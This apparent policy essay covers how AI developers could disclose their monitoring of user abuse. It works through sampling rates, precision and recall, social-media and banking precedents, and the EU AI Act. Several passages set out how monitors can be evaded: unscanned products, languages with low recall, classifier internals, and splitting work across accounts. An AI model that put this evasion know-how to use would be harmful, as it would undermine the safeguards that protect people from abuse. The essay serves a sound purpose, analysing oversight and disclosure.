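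Anthropic already publishes something like this about how it monitors its own internal use. According to ai.rud.is, the August report gives separate sampling rates for different kinds of internal traffic. The rates range from 100% for one kind of completion to 0.02% for the residual category, with 25% for certain actions by coding agents. From these rates, the blog's author could work out that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had happened on traffic sampled at only 0.2%. Anthropic described the specific weaknesses of this monitoring only in the unredacted version. A developer could report on its monitoring of users in the same way, giving the rates to the public and the exploitable details to a regulator or auditor.

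Even a breakdown by platform depends on somebody remembering to list every platform. A developer can avoid relying on memory by comparing the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its classifiers scored. Any difference that known exemptions don't explain is a gap. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an unsigned post on a technology blog, recommends a similar comparison of records. It also suggests regularly sending known violations through a filter to check that it still catches them. A daily test of this kind on the human-feedback platforms would probably have exposed the fault in May 2025, if somebody had also checked the log for the expected flag.

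Outside reviewers would have needed an assignment that covered these failures. METR (2026) reviewed only the February report's section on automated research and development, so the biological safeguards were outside its scope. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reviewer with good access can evidently reach a different conclusion from the company's, but an expert on automated research has little reason to ask which classifiers apply when a contractor uses a model.

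Since 29 April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request external review of the risk reports under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risk. It had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web. A review of the biological safeguards might also have missed the gap. If the reviewers had tested only the public chatbot and the ordinary API, they could have found the classifiers working on both. They would have had to ask about every way people could reach the models and then test each one.

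Some of the contractors spent their working days asking dangerous questions and could see that nothing blocked the answers, but they could reasonably have assumed this was deliberate. If Anthropic had told them that biological classifiers were supposed to be running, and had given them a simple way to report problems, one of them might have done so. The outside tip about the stolen API key shows that such reports can work.

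Disclosure could probably have shortened this failure if a regulator had required the right measurements and somebody had checked them. Nobody can claim as much about Tumbler Ridge, but this failure's known consequences were also much smaller, since Anthropic's review found no clear misuse. Most of the benefit would have come from taking the measurements, whether or not the public saw the results.

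Disclosing failures publicly can also prompt other developers to check for the same gaps, which Anthropic gave as one reason for reporting its own. It also warned of "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues" in its systems, which Thezvi considers the right thing to worry about. The August report describes another failure, in which filters meant to keep certain harmful transcripts out of Claude's training data had not worked for several generations of models, and nobody had noticed. The Next Web, covering the report that month, found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, which may mean that other developers had no such failures or that they had not looked for them.

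## Which figures would let an outsider judge a monitoring system?

To judge a monitoring system, an outsider would need to know how common abuse is, how much of it the monitor catches and how many of its flags are correct, with separate figures for each product. It would also help to know how quickly the company acts on a flag and how often it reverses a penalty on appeal. The figure Anthropic publishes most prominently is a count of banned accounts, which provides none of this information.

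### Why ban counts are hard to interpret

As with Anthropic's figures, a rise in bans can reflect more abuse, better detection or a change in the rules. One person can also change the total. Schultz (2019), in *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?*, gave the example of a spammer who tries to open 1,000,000 accounts from one internet address. Facebook's software deletes them before anyone sees them, and the published number of removals rises by a million. If Facebook had blocked the address beforehand, the number wouldn't have changed, because the company doesn't count blocked attempts.

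An outsider who sees only how many fake accounts a company removes can misjudge whether the problem is growing. Facebook removed 1.2 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2018 and 2.2 billion in the next, and Fortune (2019) reported that the company blamed automated attacks. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed 1 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2025 and only 687 million in the second, even though its estimate of the share of active users who were fake rose from 3% to 4%. In the second half of the year, removals rose from 692 million to 1.1 billion, and the estimated share rose from 4% to 5%.

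### A worked example

Suppose people hold 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a day, and 1,000 of them are seriously abusive. A monitor that scans them all with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would correctly flag 900 conversations and wrongly flag about 100,000.

The monitor catches 900 of the 1,000 abusive conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,999,000 harmless ones, or about 100,000. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore 900 out of roughly 100,900, or about 0.9%. Precision is this low because harmless conversations are so much more common than abusive ones that even a tiny error rate produces many false flags.

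A company that banned people on these flags alone would punish about 111 innocent users for every abuser, so it needs a second stage of review. Suppose reviewers uphold 95% of the correct flags and 1% of the wrong ones.

| | After the scan | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive conversations caught | 900 | 855 |
| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 46% |
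| Recall | 90% | 85.5% |

Review improves precision about fiftyfold and loses 45 real cases, but most of the people the company acts against are still innocent. To reach 90% precision, reviewers could uphold only about one in every thousand wrong flags, which would be hard because the harmless conversations they see are the ones that looked most like abuse. At two minutes a flag, reviewing one day's flags would also take about 420 people working eight hours each. A company might reasonably use another AI model instead, but that model could make the same mistakes as the first.

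The company could truthfully advertise this monitor as 99.9% accurate, since accuracy in the technical sense is the share of all conversations classified correctly. A monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate. The company could also quote the first stage's 90% recall without mentioning the cases lost in review, or announce 1,855 bans "after careful review" and let readers assume that it had removed 1,855 abusers.

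Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show the same problem on real data. They built a filter that removed any comment containing one of ten keywords from a set of about 1.7 million, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but found only a third of the toxic comments. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated tools but doesn't define accuracy, so a company could choose whichever measure made it look best. The researchers suggest precision and recall instead. They also note that anyone could calculate every other measure from four raw counts (correct flags, wrong flags, missed abuse and harmless material correctly left alone), but missed abuse is hard to count.

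### Estimating precision and prevalence

A company can estimate precision by having people recheck a random sample of the actions it took. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the company's process, which sometimes uses two reviewers for each item and a third to settle disagreements. At one point the page gives the number of correct decisions as the number of mistakes, which suggests that these measures are easy to confuse. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision at the end of June averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about one in eleven of the Facebook actions it measured was wrong. The AI developers' main transparency pages don't include unflattering figures of this kind.

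Random samples also work for prevalence if the abuse is fairly common. Wei and colleagues set the goal of an estimate within 20% of the true value, with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the sample size is

*n* = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − *p*) / *p*

where *p* is the prevalence. For abuse in 1% of conversations, somebody would have to label about 9,500 of them. In the worked example, where prevalence is one in 100,000, the number is about 9.6 million. A sample of 10,000 would have a 90% chance of containing no abuse at all.

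To measure rare abuse, a company can use its classifier to help choose which items to sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day. An item's chance of selection depends on how many people saw it and on its risk score. A small constant gives items with very low scores some chance of selection too. The estimate corrects for these unequal chances by counting an item with fifty times the usual chance of selection a fiftieth as much. A poor classifier therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't make it systematically too high or too low. In three policy areas, Pinterest found between 6 and 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. But in a simulation, relying much more heavily on the scores made the margin of error 2.9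 times as wide.

Even with an elevenfold gain, labeling 100,000 conversations would turn up only about 11 abusive ones if abuse were as rare as in the worked example. The 100 that the monitor missed would be even harder to find, because they are scattered among 99.9 million unflagged conversations. If staff read 10,000 of those at random and found no abuse, they could rule out only totals above about 30,000 missed abusive conversations, so they couldn't tell a recall of 90% from a recall of 3%. Weighted sampling helps find missed conversations that scored just below the threshold, but it doesn't help much with abuse that the classifier scored very low.

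Labelling mistakes make matters worse. Dobi and colleagues give the formula

measured prevalence = *r* × *θ* + *f* × (1 − *θ*)

where *θ* is the true prevalence, *r* is the labeller's recall and *f* is its false positive rate. If 0.1% of items break the rules and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the violations it counts are not violations. At one in 100,000, the same labeller would overstate prevalence a hundredfold. A company that knows *f* can solve the equation for *θ*, but it has to know *f* very precisely. If it believed the rate was 0.09% when it was really 0.1%, its corrected estimate for the worked example would be about 12,000 abusive conversations instead of 1,000. People should therefore check every item that an AI labeller marks as serious abuse. In a random sample of 100,000 conversations, this labeller would produce only about a hundred wrong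 marks, so the task is manageable.

A developer can also publish only an upper limit. Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) did this for terrorism and for child nudity and sexual exploitation, which were too rare to measure by its standard method. The company said only that such content made up fewer than three in every 10,000 views. This was honest but vague, since the same limit in the worked example would allow for 30,000 abusive conversations.

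### Planted tests and the other figures

Recall is easier to estimate if testers write abusive conversations themselves, send them through the system and count the flags. Suppose the monitor catches 270 out of 300. Its estimated recall is 90%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.034

or about 3.4 percentage points either way. With only 30 tests the margin would be nearly 11 points, so a company that wanted equally precise figures for ten kinds of abuse would need about 3,000 tests. That is still far fewer than 9.6 million labels, and nobody has to read a real user's chats.

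The margin of error accounts only for luck in which cases the monitor catches. It doesn't account for testers who write obvious attacks or write them only in English, and a monitor could do well on such tests while missing most real abuse. To test whether the monitor can detect abuse across conversations, testers would also have to spread some attacks over several accounts. Whoever runs the tests should hide the cases from the staff who tune the classifier, who could otherwise adjust it until it passed.

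Testers should send cases through every product to check the company's coverage figures and find gaps like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Abusers may prefer products the company doesn't scan, so its overall recall could be lower than its coverage suggests.

A company could publish both the median time from flag to action and the time within which it had dealt with 90% of flags, because the median can look good even when the hardest cases wait for weeks. The time from first misuse to ban, which threat reports also lack, would reveal misuse that was flagged late.

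Appeals are a poor substitute for checking a sample of bans. Suppose the company in the worked example bans all 1,855 people, of whom about 1,000 are innocent. Fifty innocent people and 100 guilty ones appeal, and the company reverses 45 bans. It could report that it reversed 30% of the bans that people appealed, or 2.4% of all bans, even though 54% of all bans were wrong. Reversal rates are more useful as a warning that something has changed, as when Anthropic's rate rose suddenly.

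### What social media companies learned

Facebook began explaining prevalence to the public in 2018, and its experience is the closest precedent for AI developers. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defined prevalence as the share of all views that go to content breaking a given rule. The company counted views because a post that a million people see in ten minutes does more harm than one that ten people see in half an hour.

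Facebook agreed to publish a figure for hate speech, and to undergo an independent audit, under pressure from an advertising boycott that civil rights groups organised in the summer of 2020 (The Jakarta Post, 2020). The Anti-Defamation League, one of those groups, complained that the figure still lacked context. A year later, *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) put it at about 5 views in 10,000. Publishing the figure let the company advertise its progress and let critics challenge a specific claim.

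In a complaint described by Social Media Today, 33 US states contrasted Meta's published rate for hate speech, 10 or 11 views in 10,000, with an internal survey in which 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users reported witnessing hate speech or discrimination. The states considered the published rate misleading, but both sets of figures may be right. If 10 views in every 10,000 are hate speech, spread evenly, someone who looks at 200 posts has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. Meta could have avoided much of this argument by publishing the share of users who see hate speech alongside the share of views that contain it.

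The argument came up again at a trial in August 2026. Tech Brew reported that Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook safety manager, testified that Meta's measure of harm was "very narrow". Meta settled within days for up to $17.1 billion and denied the allegations, so the trial ended without a verdict on the figures (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The settlement does show that authorities can set numerical limits on errors. Meta's age checks must keep their false positive rate to 10% for users aged 16 and 17 and to 3% for those aged 13 to 15, subject to independent testing (Benjamin, 2026, *Meta commits to make platforms less harmful, but questions remain over implementation*).

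Published estimates also need corrections and outside checks. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records that the company raised one estimate for violent content from between 0.05% and 0.06% of views to about 0.07%. Twitter's estimate that fewer than 5% of its users were spam or fake accounts gave Elon Musk a reason, or perhaps a pretext, to try to abandon his purchase of the company in 2022. *Fake accounts on social media, epistemic uncertainty* (2023) draws on that dispute to argue for independent audits of such figures. Meta did hire auditors, and its *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes the conclusion that its metrics for late 2021 were "fairly stated" under specified criteria. Such an audit can confirm that a company followed its own definition of hate speech, but not that the definition was sensible.

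AI developers can't copy all of this. Counting views makes little sense when a chat has one reader, and a single useful answer to a bomb-maker matters more than a thousand rude ones. Surveys would also work for only some problems. *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026) describes a standard survey that asks American teenagers about the harms they meet on each platform, so that parents and policymakers can compare platforms. People planning crimes won't report their plans in a survey. But a similar survey could ask chatbot users whether a company had wrongly blocked or banned them, and the company wouldn't control the answers.

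### Proposals for standard figures

Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan proposed that AI companies publish regular reports on harmful output. A company would define each category of harm, explain how it detects that harm and report how often users encountered it (in effect, prevalence). It would also describe its safety filters and enforcement and analyze how well each works (in effect, recall).

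In *Grounding AI Policy*, Gabriel Nicholas (2024) of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, focuses on ordinary use. He wants companies to report how often people ask chatbots for medical, financial or election information. He gives the example of Google, which stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the change did more to prevent misinformation or to block useful answers, because they didn't know how many people had asked such questions. The same question arises whenever a monitor blocks harmless use, so developers should publish the number of wrongly flagged conversations as well as the rate.

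Companies may object to the cost. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a report needs only a small sample and that software can do most of the sorting, with people making the final judgments. They are right about common harms such as bad medical advice, but the worked example shows that a small random sample is useless for the rarest and most serious ones. However, labelling has become much cheaper since they wrote, with Dobi and colleagues reporting that language models cut the cost of a thousand labels by about 95%. A company could reasonably report prevalence for common abuse and, for rare abuse, recall on planted tests and an upper limit on prevalence.

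Companies also worry that disclosure would help competitors. Nicholas cites a case in which researchers trained a model on 70,000 conversations that users had shared and got about 90% of GPT-4's performance for $300. This is a good reason to be careful about releasing conversations, but it doesn't apply to error rates, which can't be used to train a rival chatbot.

Comparing these figures between companies is harder. A false positive rate of 0.1% per message becomes about 2% per conversation if each conversation has 20 messages and the errors are independent. Precision also depends on how much abuse a service attracts. If the monitor in the worked example ran on a service with ten times as much abuse, its precision before review would rise from 0.9% to about 8%, even though the monitor was no better. Comparing companies by precision would therefore favour those with the most abuse. Recall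 on a common set of planted tests would be a fairer comparison, at least between products that do similar things.

Finally, companies can choose definitions that suit them. Suppose the company in the worked example also counts spam as abuse, and its monitor correctly flags a million spam conversations. Its overall precision before review rises to 91%, while its flags for serious abuse are as unreliable as before. Separate figures for each kind of abuse would prevent this, if someone other than the company defined the categories. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, found a similar weakness in laws on training data, which often require disclosures too general to serve the laws' aims.

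Definitions also have to change as abuse changes, and a new definition can create a false trend. Pinterest records each version of its policies and periodically relabels old samples to keep its figures comparable. An AI developer could keep its own figures comparable by publishing them under both the old and new definitions for one period. But Pinterest keeps the levels of abuse under its most sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders know how carefully it measures that abuse but not how common it is.

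## Does disclosure help people evade monitoring?

Disclosure helps people evade monitoring when it gives them information they could not easily have found themselves and can use before the developer changes its system. Naming an unmonitored product would help them, but publishing an overall error rate or the number of people who review flags mostly wouldn't. Companies and police forces often make the much broader claim that revealing almost anything about a detection system weakens it.

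### The case for secrecy

People who abuse a service change their behaviour when they learn how it detects abuse. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) describe four ways people try to mislead a system that assesses them. They can avoid the system, change the behaviour it measures, give it false information, or submit so many misleading cases that its alerts become useless. All of these are easier for someone who knows what the system checks for.

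One example is a set of guidelines that told American police how to recognise drug couriers on major highways. The signs included fast-food bags in the car and a key ring with only one key. Couriers don't need either to carry drugs, so those who learned the list could stop displaying them, while innocent travellers who hadn't heard of it would carry on as before. Suppose police stop 60 couriers and 40 innocent drivers because of one sign. If half the couriers stop displaying it, the share of stopped drivers who are couriers falls from 60% to 43%, and police still stop all 40 innocent drivers.

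Disclosing a gap in coverage helps abusers even more, because they only have to move to where no one is monitoring. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, reject most claims that disclosure leads to cheating, but they accept this one. If the police check for drunk drivers at only a few places, a driver who knows those places can avoid them.

Research on software flaws also supports some caution. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets.

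People who know how a detector works can use that knowledge to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the example of Grover, a model that researchers built to write fake news and help detect it. When the researchers removed the articles their detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make detectors freely available.

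### The case against secrecy

Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains why a key makes a better secret than a design. Users can change keys easily and use different ones in different places, so a leak does limited damage. Designers can also calculate how hard a random key would be to guess, which nobody can do for a design.

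Secrecy can also protect a bad system from criticism. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a software company that screens job applicants by checking which computer magazines they subscribe to. The company would have good reason to hide this, because anyone can take out a subscription. Grades in software engineering would be a better test, and the company could announce that it uses them, because the easiest way to get good grades is usually to learn the subject. Companies that rely on weak evidence have the most to lose from disclosure, so their warnings about cheating may be sincere but still a poor argument for secrecy.

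American police usually can't keep their reasons secret, because they have to explain why they arrested or searched someone. Bambauer and Zarsky suggest that police rely instead on things drug couriers can't easily change. For example, police can patrol bridges that couriers have to cross, or use dogs to smell the drugs. An AI developer could similarly look for behaviour that the abuse itself requires. Someone who runs a large spam campaign has to produce a lot of spam, even if he knows the developer measures volume.

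### Swire's model

Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a 2004 article by Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief privacy adviser to the Clinton administration. Swire tried to explain why cryptographers favour openness and soldiers favour secrecy. He argued that whether disclosure helps security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

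| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

How much disclosure helps attackers depends partly on what they can already learn by attacking. Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, a 2001 draft of the same argument, compares a hidden pit with a hidden camera. A pit may catch the first intruder, but others soon learn to walk around it. An intruder can pass a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists. Secrecy therefore works well for surveillance but poorly for software that thousands of people can attack repeatedly with little effort.

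Shostack (2004), in *Swire on Disclosure*, notes that Swire uses the variable *L* for how much an attacker learns from each attack. Commenting on Shostack's blog, Swire agreed that *L* is often hard to estimate but thought surveillance was the one clear case where everything depends on keeping sources and methods secret.

Users can detect only some of what a usage monitoring pipeline does. They see when a classifier blocks an answer and can try again, but they learn nothing if it silently flags the conversation for a reviewer. If the company bans them, they learn that it noticed something, but not necessarily what.

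British intelligence had a similar problem in the First World War when it decoded the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. The British wanted the Americans to know about the offer, but they made the leak appear to come from the Mexican government so that Germany would not realise they could read its codes. A developer that bans accounts as soon as it flags them likewise reveals more about its monitoring than one that waits, although waiting lets the abuse continue.

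Three questions matter most in applying Swire's model to AI monitoring: how easily an abuser could discover a fact by testing the system, how quickly the developer could change its defence, and how many other people could use that fact to improve a defence.

Disclosure helps some abusers more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps people of middling ability most, because experts can often work things out for themselves and people with little skill can't use what they read.

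Swire thinks disclosure does the most good when many separate organisations have to protect themselves and nobody can order them to do so. But an AI developer can usually update its own monitor for all its users at once. The outsiders most likely to help are researchers, auditors and other developers, and the company could tell them in confidence about a technical weakness. The security case for publishing technical details is therefore weaker than it is for open-source software.

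Disclosure can also help the public check for abuses of power. Swire considered whether the FBI should publish the code of Carnivore, its system for monitoring email. He doubted that publication would make Carnivore work better and found it plausible that it would help people evade the system. But he thought publication might still be justified if the public gained more from being able to check for abuses than it lost in security. The same reasoning applies to a company that reads private chats.

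### How much evidence is there from AI?

There seems to be no published study of whether people abused an AI model more successfully after its developer revealed something about its monitoring. The closest experiments involve other kinds of AI systems.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on 181 image-recognition models. Each attack makes tiny changes to a picture so that the model mislabels it. The attacker can't practise on the target model, so he prepares the changes on a substitute. Some targets had special defences, and attacks worked better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. Revealing only whether a model has defences could therefore help an attacker.

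This advantage varied greatly. On one set of pictures, attackers who correctly assumed the target was undefended reduced its accuracy by about 49 percentage points more than those who prepared for a defended one. When the target did have defences, preparing for them could reduce accuracy by as little as 5 points more. An attacker who had to guess would probably assume there were no defences, and learning of them might then help only slightly. The experiment also leaves out the main feature of a public chatbot, which is that anyone can test it.

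Knowing exactly how a classifier works is much more useful to evaders. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a contest in which one side disguised AI training and the other tried to detect it from chip activity. Evaders with access to the classifier's internals succeeded up to 94% of the time. After the defenders retrained it on those tactics, it caught every tactic it had seen and 43% to 87% of the uses of new ones.

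A good cipher stays secure after its design is published, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, but this classifier failed badly until its owners changed it. AI developers should aim to meet that standard, but it isn't safe to assume their present systems do. It would be reckless to publish a working copy of a classifier on the grounds that secrecy never works.

Publishing a general description is less risky, and it can help outsiders find faults. Anthropic has published the general design of its Constitutional Classifiers, but there is no public measure of whether attackers did better afterwards. The effects are clearer for Clio, because Annamalai and colleagues used its published details to build a copy and expose the weakness of its privacy check. These attackers were researchers who reported what they found, and their target was users' privacy, so the case doesn't show what would happen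 if criminals read the design of an abuse monitor.

Deliberate testing also helped Brown and colleagues improve their monitor for linked accounts. This is good evidence that inviting attacks exposes weaknesses, but the testers were working with the researchers, so we can learn little from it about the effect of public disclosure.

### Which facts lose their value?

Most facts about monitoring include some details that an abuser could use and others that would hardly help him. The table separates the two using the three questions above, because no experiment has tested the details individually.

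| | Little use to an abuser | Useful to an abuser |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | How much harmless use the system flags as a result | The exact score, if he can also run the classifier |
| Signals | Broad types, and behaviour that the abuse requires | Specific signs that he can easily avoid |
| Coverage | The size of a large random sample | Which products or customers go unscanned |
| Error rates | Overall figures, and recall for each kind of abuse | Languages or products with low recall |
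| Retention | Standard storage periods, for most purposes | How far back the software looks for connections |
| Staffing | Numbers, training and workload of reviewers | Hours or languages without reviewers |
| Referral policy | General criteria and total referrals | Detailed cut-offs, and whether the company has reported him |

A classifier's threshold, such as 0.8, helps an abuser only if they have a copy of the classifier to run. Even then, the developer can change the threshold quickly, which makes it a fairly good secret in Kerckhoffs's sense. The public has little use for the threshold and can learn much more from the false positive rate it produces.

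Cofone and Strandburg point out that banks disclose which facts they consider in a loan application but not how much each one counts. The list doesn't help applicants much in gaming the decision, partly because income and employment are hard to fake. This argument is weaker for AI monitoring, because an abuser can send many trial messages and freely change their wording. A developer can safely say, as Microsoft does, that it looks for repeated attempts to get around its safeguards. It should not disclose the particular phrases or technical traces it looks for if an abuser could remove them and still get what he wants.

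**Coverage.** The danger depends on how the developer chooses what to scan. If it scans a random 25% of conversations, someone who has ten abusive ones can't tell which it will choose. The chance that it scans at least one is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

or about 94%. The developer can publish the rate because the random choice remains secret, like a key. If it scans everything except one product, its coverage may be much higher than 25%, but anyone who learns the name of that product can avoid the monitor completely. Very low rates are also sensitive. At 0.2%, the rate Anthropic used for some internal traffic, the chance of scanning at least one of the ten is only about 2%, so publishing the figure would reassure an abuser.

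**Error rates.** Suppose a monitor catches 90% of abuse. An abuser who learns this knows that one attempt in ten gets through, but not which one. However, the monitor might catch 95% of abuse in English, which accounts for nine-tenths of the total, and only 45% in other languages. An abuser who knew this could raise the chance of escaping detection from 5% to 55% by switching languages. People who speak those other languages have the strongest interest in the figure because the monitor protects them least, so the developer should not be able to hide it from everyone.

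Publishing recall for each kind of abuse is safer than publishing it by language or product, because a person can change language or product much more easily than he can change his aim. A fraudster gains nothing from learning that the monitor is bad at detecting bomb-making. A low figure for fraud would help him a little, since it might persuade him that an attempt is worth the risk, but if he can easily test the service, he could find this out anyway. Criminals who probe a classifier every day would gain little from published error rates, because they already know more about how well their own methods work than they could learn from an average.

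Customers need to know how long a company keeps their messages, and several companies already publish this. An abuser could try to wait until the company deletes his earlier messages, but that would slow him down, and the company may keep flagged material for longer. There is less reason to publish how far back the monitoring software looks when it connects accounts. Hardly anyone but an abuser needs that number, and knowing it could let him plan on a shorter wait than the published retention period suggests.

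If a company disclosed that it employs 400 reviewers and gives each one two minutes per flag, abusers could do very little with that information, but outsiders could use it to judge whether the review is serious. The company would have good reason to withhold the reviewers' names and working hours, but not their number.

**Referral policy.** A general statement that the developer reports credible threats may deter some people from making threats. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish between people who respond to a rule by improving their conduct and people who only make their conduct look better. Someone who abandons a plan is in the first group, and someone who keeps the plan but stops mentioning it is in the second. The developer can't easily tell them apart, so it should be more careful about disclosing detailed examples of what falls just short of a referral than about disclosing the general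 policy.

### How banks keep reports secret

Banks in the United States must report suspicious transactions to the government without telling the customer, but the rules for when to report are public. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, lists them in its notice *Confidentiality Requirements for Suspicious Activity Reports*. For example, a firm must file a report if it suspects that a transaction involves money from crime or has no apparent lawful purpose.

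The suspicious activity report itself is confidential. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, sets out the rules for businesses such as money-transfer services in *Disclosure Prohibited*. A firm may not tell anyone involved in the transaction that it has filed a report. If anyone other than FinCEN, a regulator or a law enforcement agency subpoenas the report, the firm must refuse and inform FinCEN. FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010) allows the government to release reports only to fulfil official duties.

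FinCEN (2012) says suspicious activity reports are kept secret because disclosure could warn suspects, discourage firms from filing, and endanger the people who file. Anyone who reveals a report without permission may face civil or criminal penalties. The secrecy doesn't prevent official scrutiny, and FinCEN (2010) notes that investigators and examiners were making wider use of the information in the reports.

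This is a useful precedent for referrals by AI developers. It supports not telling a suspect that a company has reported him, at least while the police investigate, but it doesn't support hiding the yearly number of referrals, since a total wouldn't alert any particular suspect. It also shows that an authority can examine reports that the public never sees, and developers and auditors could copy that arrangement.

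In banking, a transaction that seems designed to evade the reporting rules is itself one of the grounds for a report. A customer who keeps his payments below a published limit may therefore give the bank a new reason to report him. AI developers can likewise treat apparent attempts at evasion as a warning sign, although they will sometimes suspect people who are only curious about how the safeguards work.

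The comparison with banks is limited because banks have to identify their customers, while a chatbot company may know little more than an email address. A customer who never learns of a report also can't correct a mistake in it. That is a strong reason not to apply the same secrecy to bans, since users need to know about a ban to appeal it.

### Publishing a gap after closing it

Many facts are dangerous only for a while. If a developer finds that one of its products has no monitoring, publishing this at once would invite abuse. Once the developer has fixed the problem, the information is much less useful to abusers but still useful to everyone else.

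For decades, computer security specialists have prepared fixes for flaws before announcing them. Swire's interviews with them suggested that knowledge of a new attack often spreads surprisingly slowly, partly because many attackers can only follow instructions written by others. Defenders therefore often have time to prepare a fix first. Anthropic similarly disclosed the gap on its contractor platforms about four months after closing it.

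Delay works less well when other companies may have the same fault. Anthropic's announcement could have prompted an attacker to try another developer's contractor platform. A company in this position could first warn its competitors privately and give them a few weeks to check. It could also publish in general terms. Swire describes a security expert, Richard Smith, who explained flaws clearly enough for professionals to recognise them but left out the instructions an unskilled attacker would need. Anthropic did something similar when it withheld a few clusters from outside researchers.

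Some weaknesses have no quick fix. Shevlane and Dafoe recall that in 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the locking system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. AI monitors also have such weaknesses. For example, no method yet catches every harmful project that people split between accounts. A company that promised to publish each weakness after fixing it might never have to disclose the worst ones.

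A deadline would prevent this. The developer could tell a regulator about a serious gap immediately and publish the details once the gap was closed. If the gap was still open after, say, six months, the developer would publish only a general account of the problem and what it was doing about it. The right period probably depends on how quickly a competent company could fix the gap, and there is too little experience with AI monitoring to set it with much confidence.

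When the company eventually announces the gap, it should give the dates when the gap opened and when the company discovered and closed it. By then these dates are almost useless to an abuser, but they let outsiders see how long users were at risk and whether the company delayed the announcement because the gap was still open or because it was embarrassed.

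## What does the law already require?

None of the main AI and online safety laws in force in the EU, the United States, Britain or Australia requires an AI developer to disclose how much of its traffic it scans for abuse or how much of the abuse it catches. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest, because companies must report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but they can choose how to measure both. Laws on catastrophic risk mostly require safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Laws on harmful content and child safety require counts and descriptions, and several only partly cover chatbots.

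### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates models, whether people use them through a chatbot or a programming interface. It places its strictest duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, these companies have had to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules.

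The Act doesn't spell out what a company should do about its users' conversations. The detail is in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed. Signatories must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also keep gathering information after a model's release. Suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and records of how people have broken the model's rules. Signatories can choose among these, so two companies could both comply while one studied its logs closely and the other relied largely on feedback.

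Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, including its risks and the safeguards against them. They publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. If a signatory relies on a classifier to argue that a model is safe, the AI Office can reasonably expect evidence that the classifier works, but the code sets no standard figures for coverage, recall or false positives.

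Anthropic's eleven-month gap on its contractor platforms shows how these rules might apply. The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on harm, such as a death or a major security breach, and Anthropic found no clear misuse. However, signatories must also update a model's report when something seriously undermines their case that the model's risks are acceptable. Discovering the gap would probably have required such an update. The AI Office would then have learned of the gap, but the public might not have.

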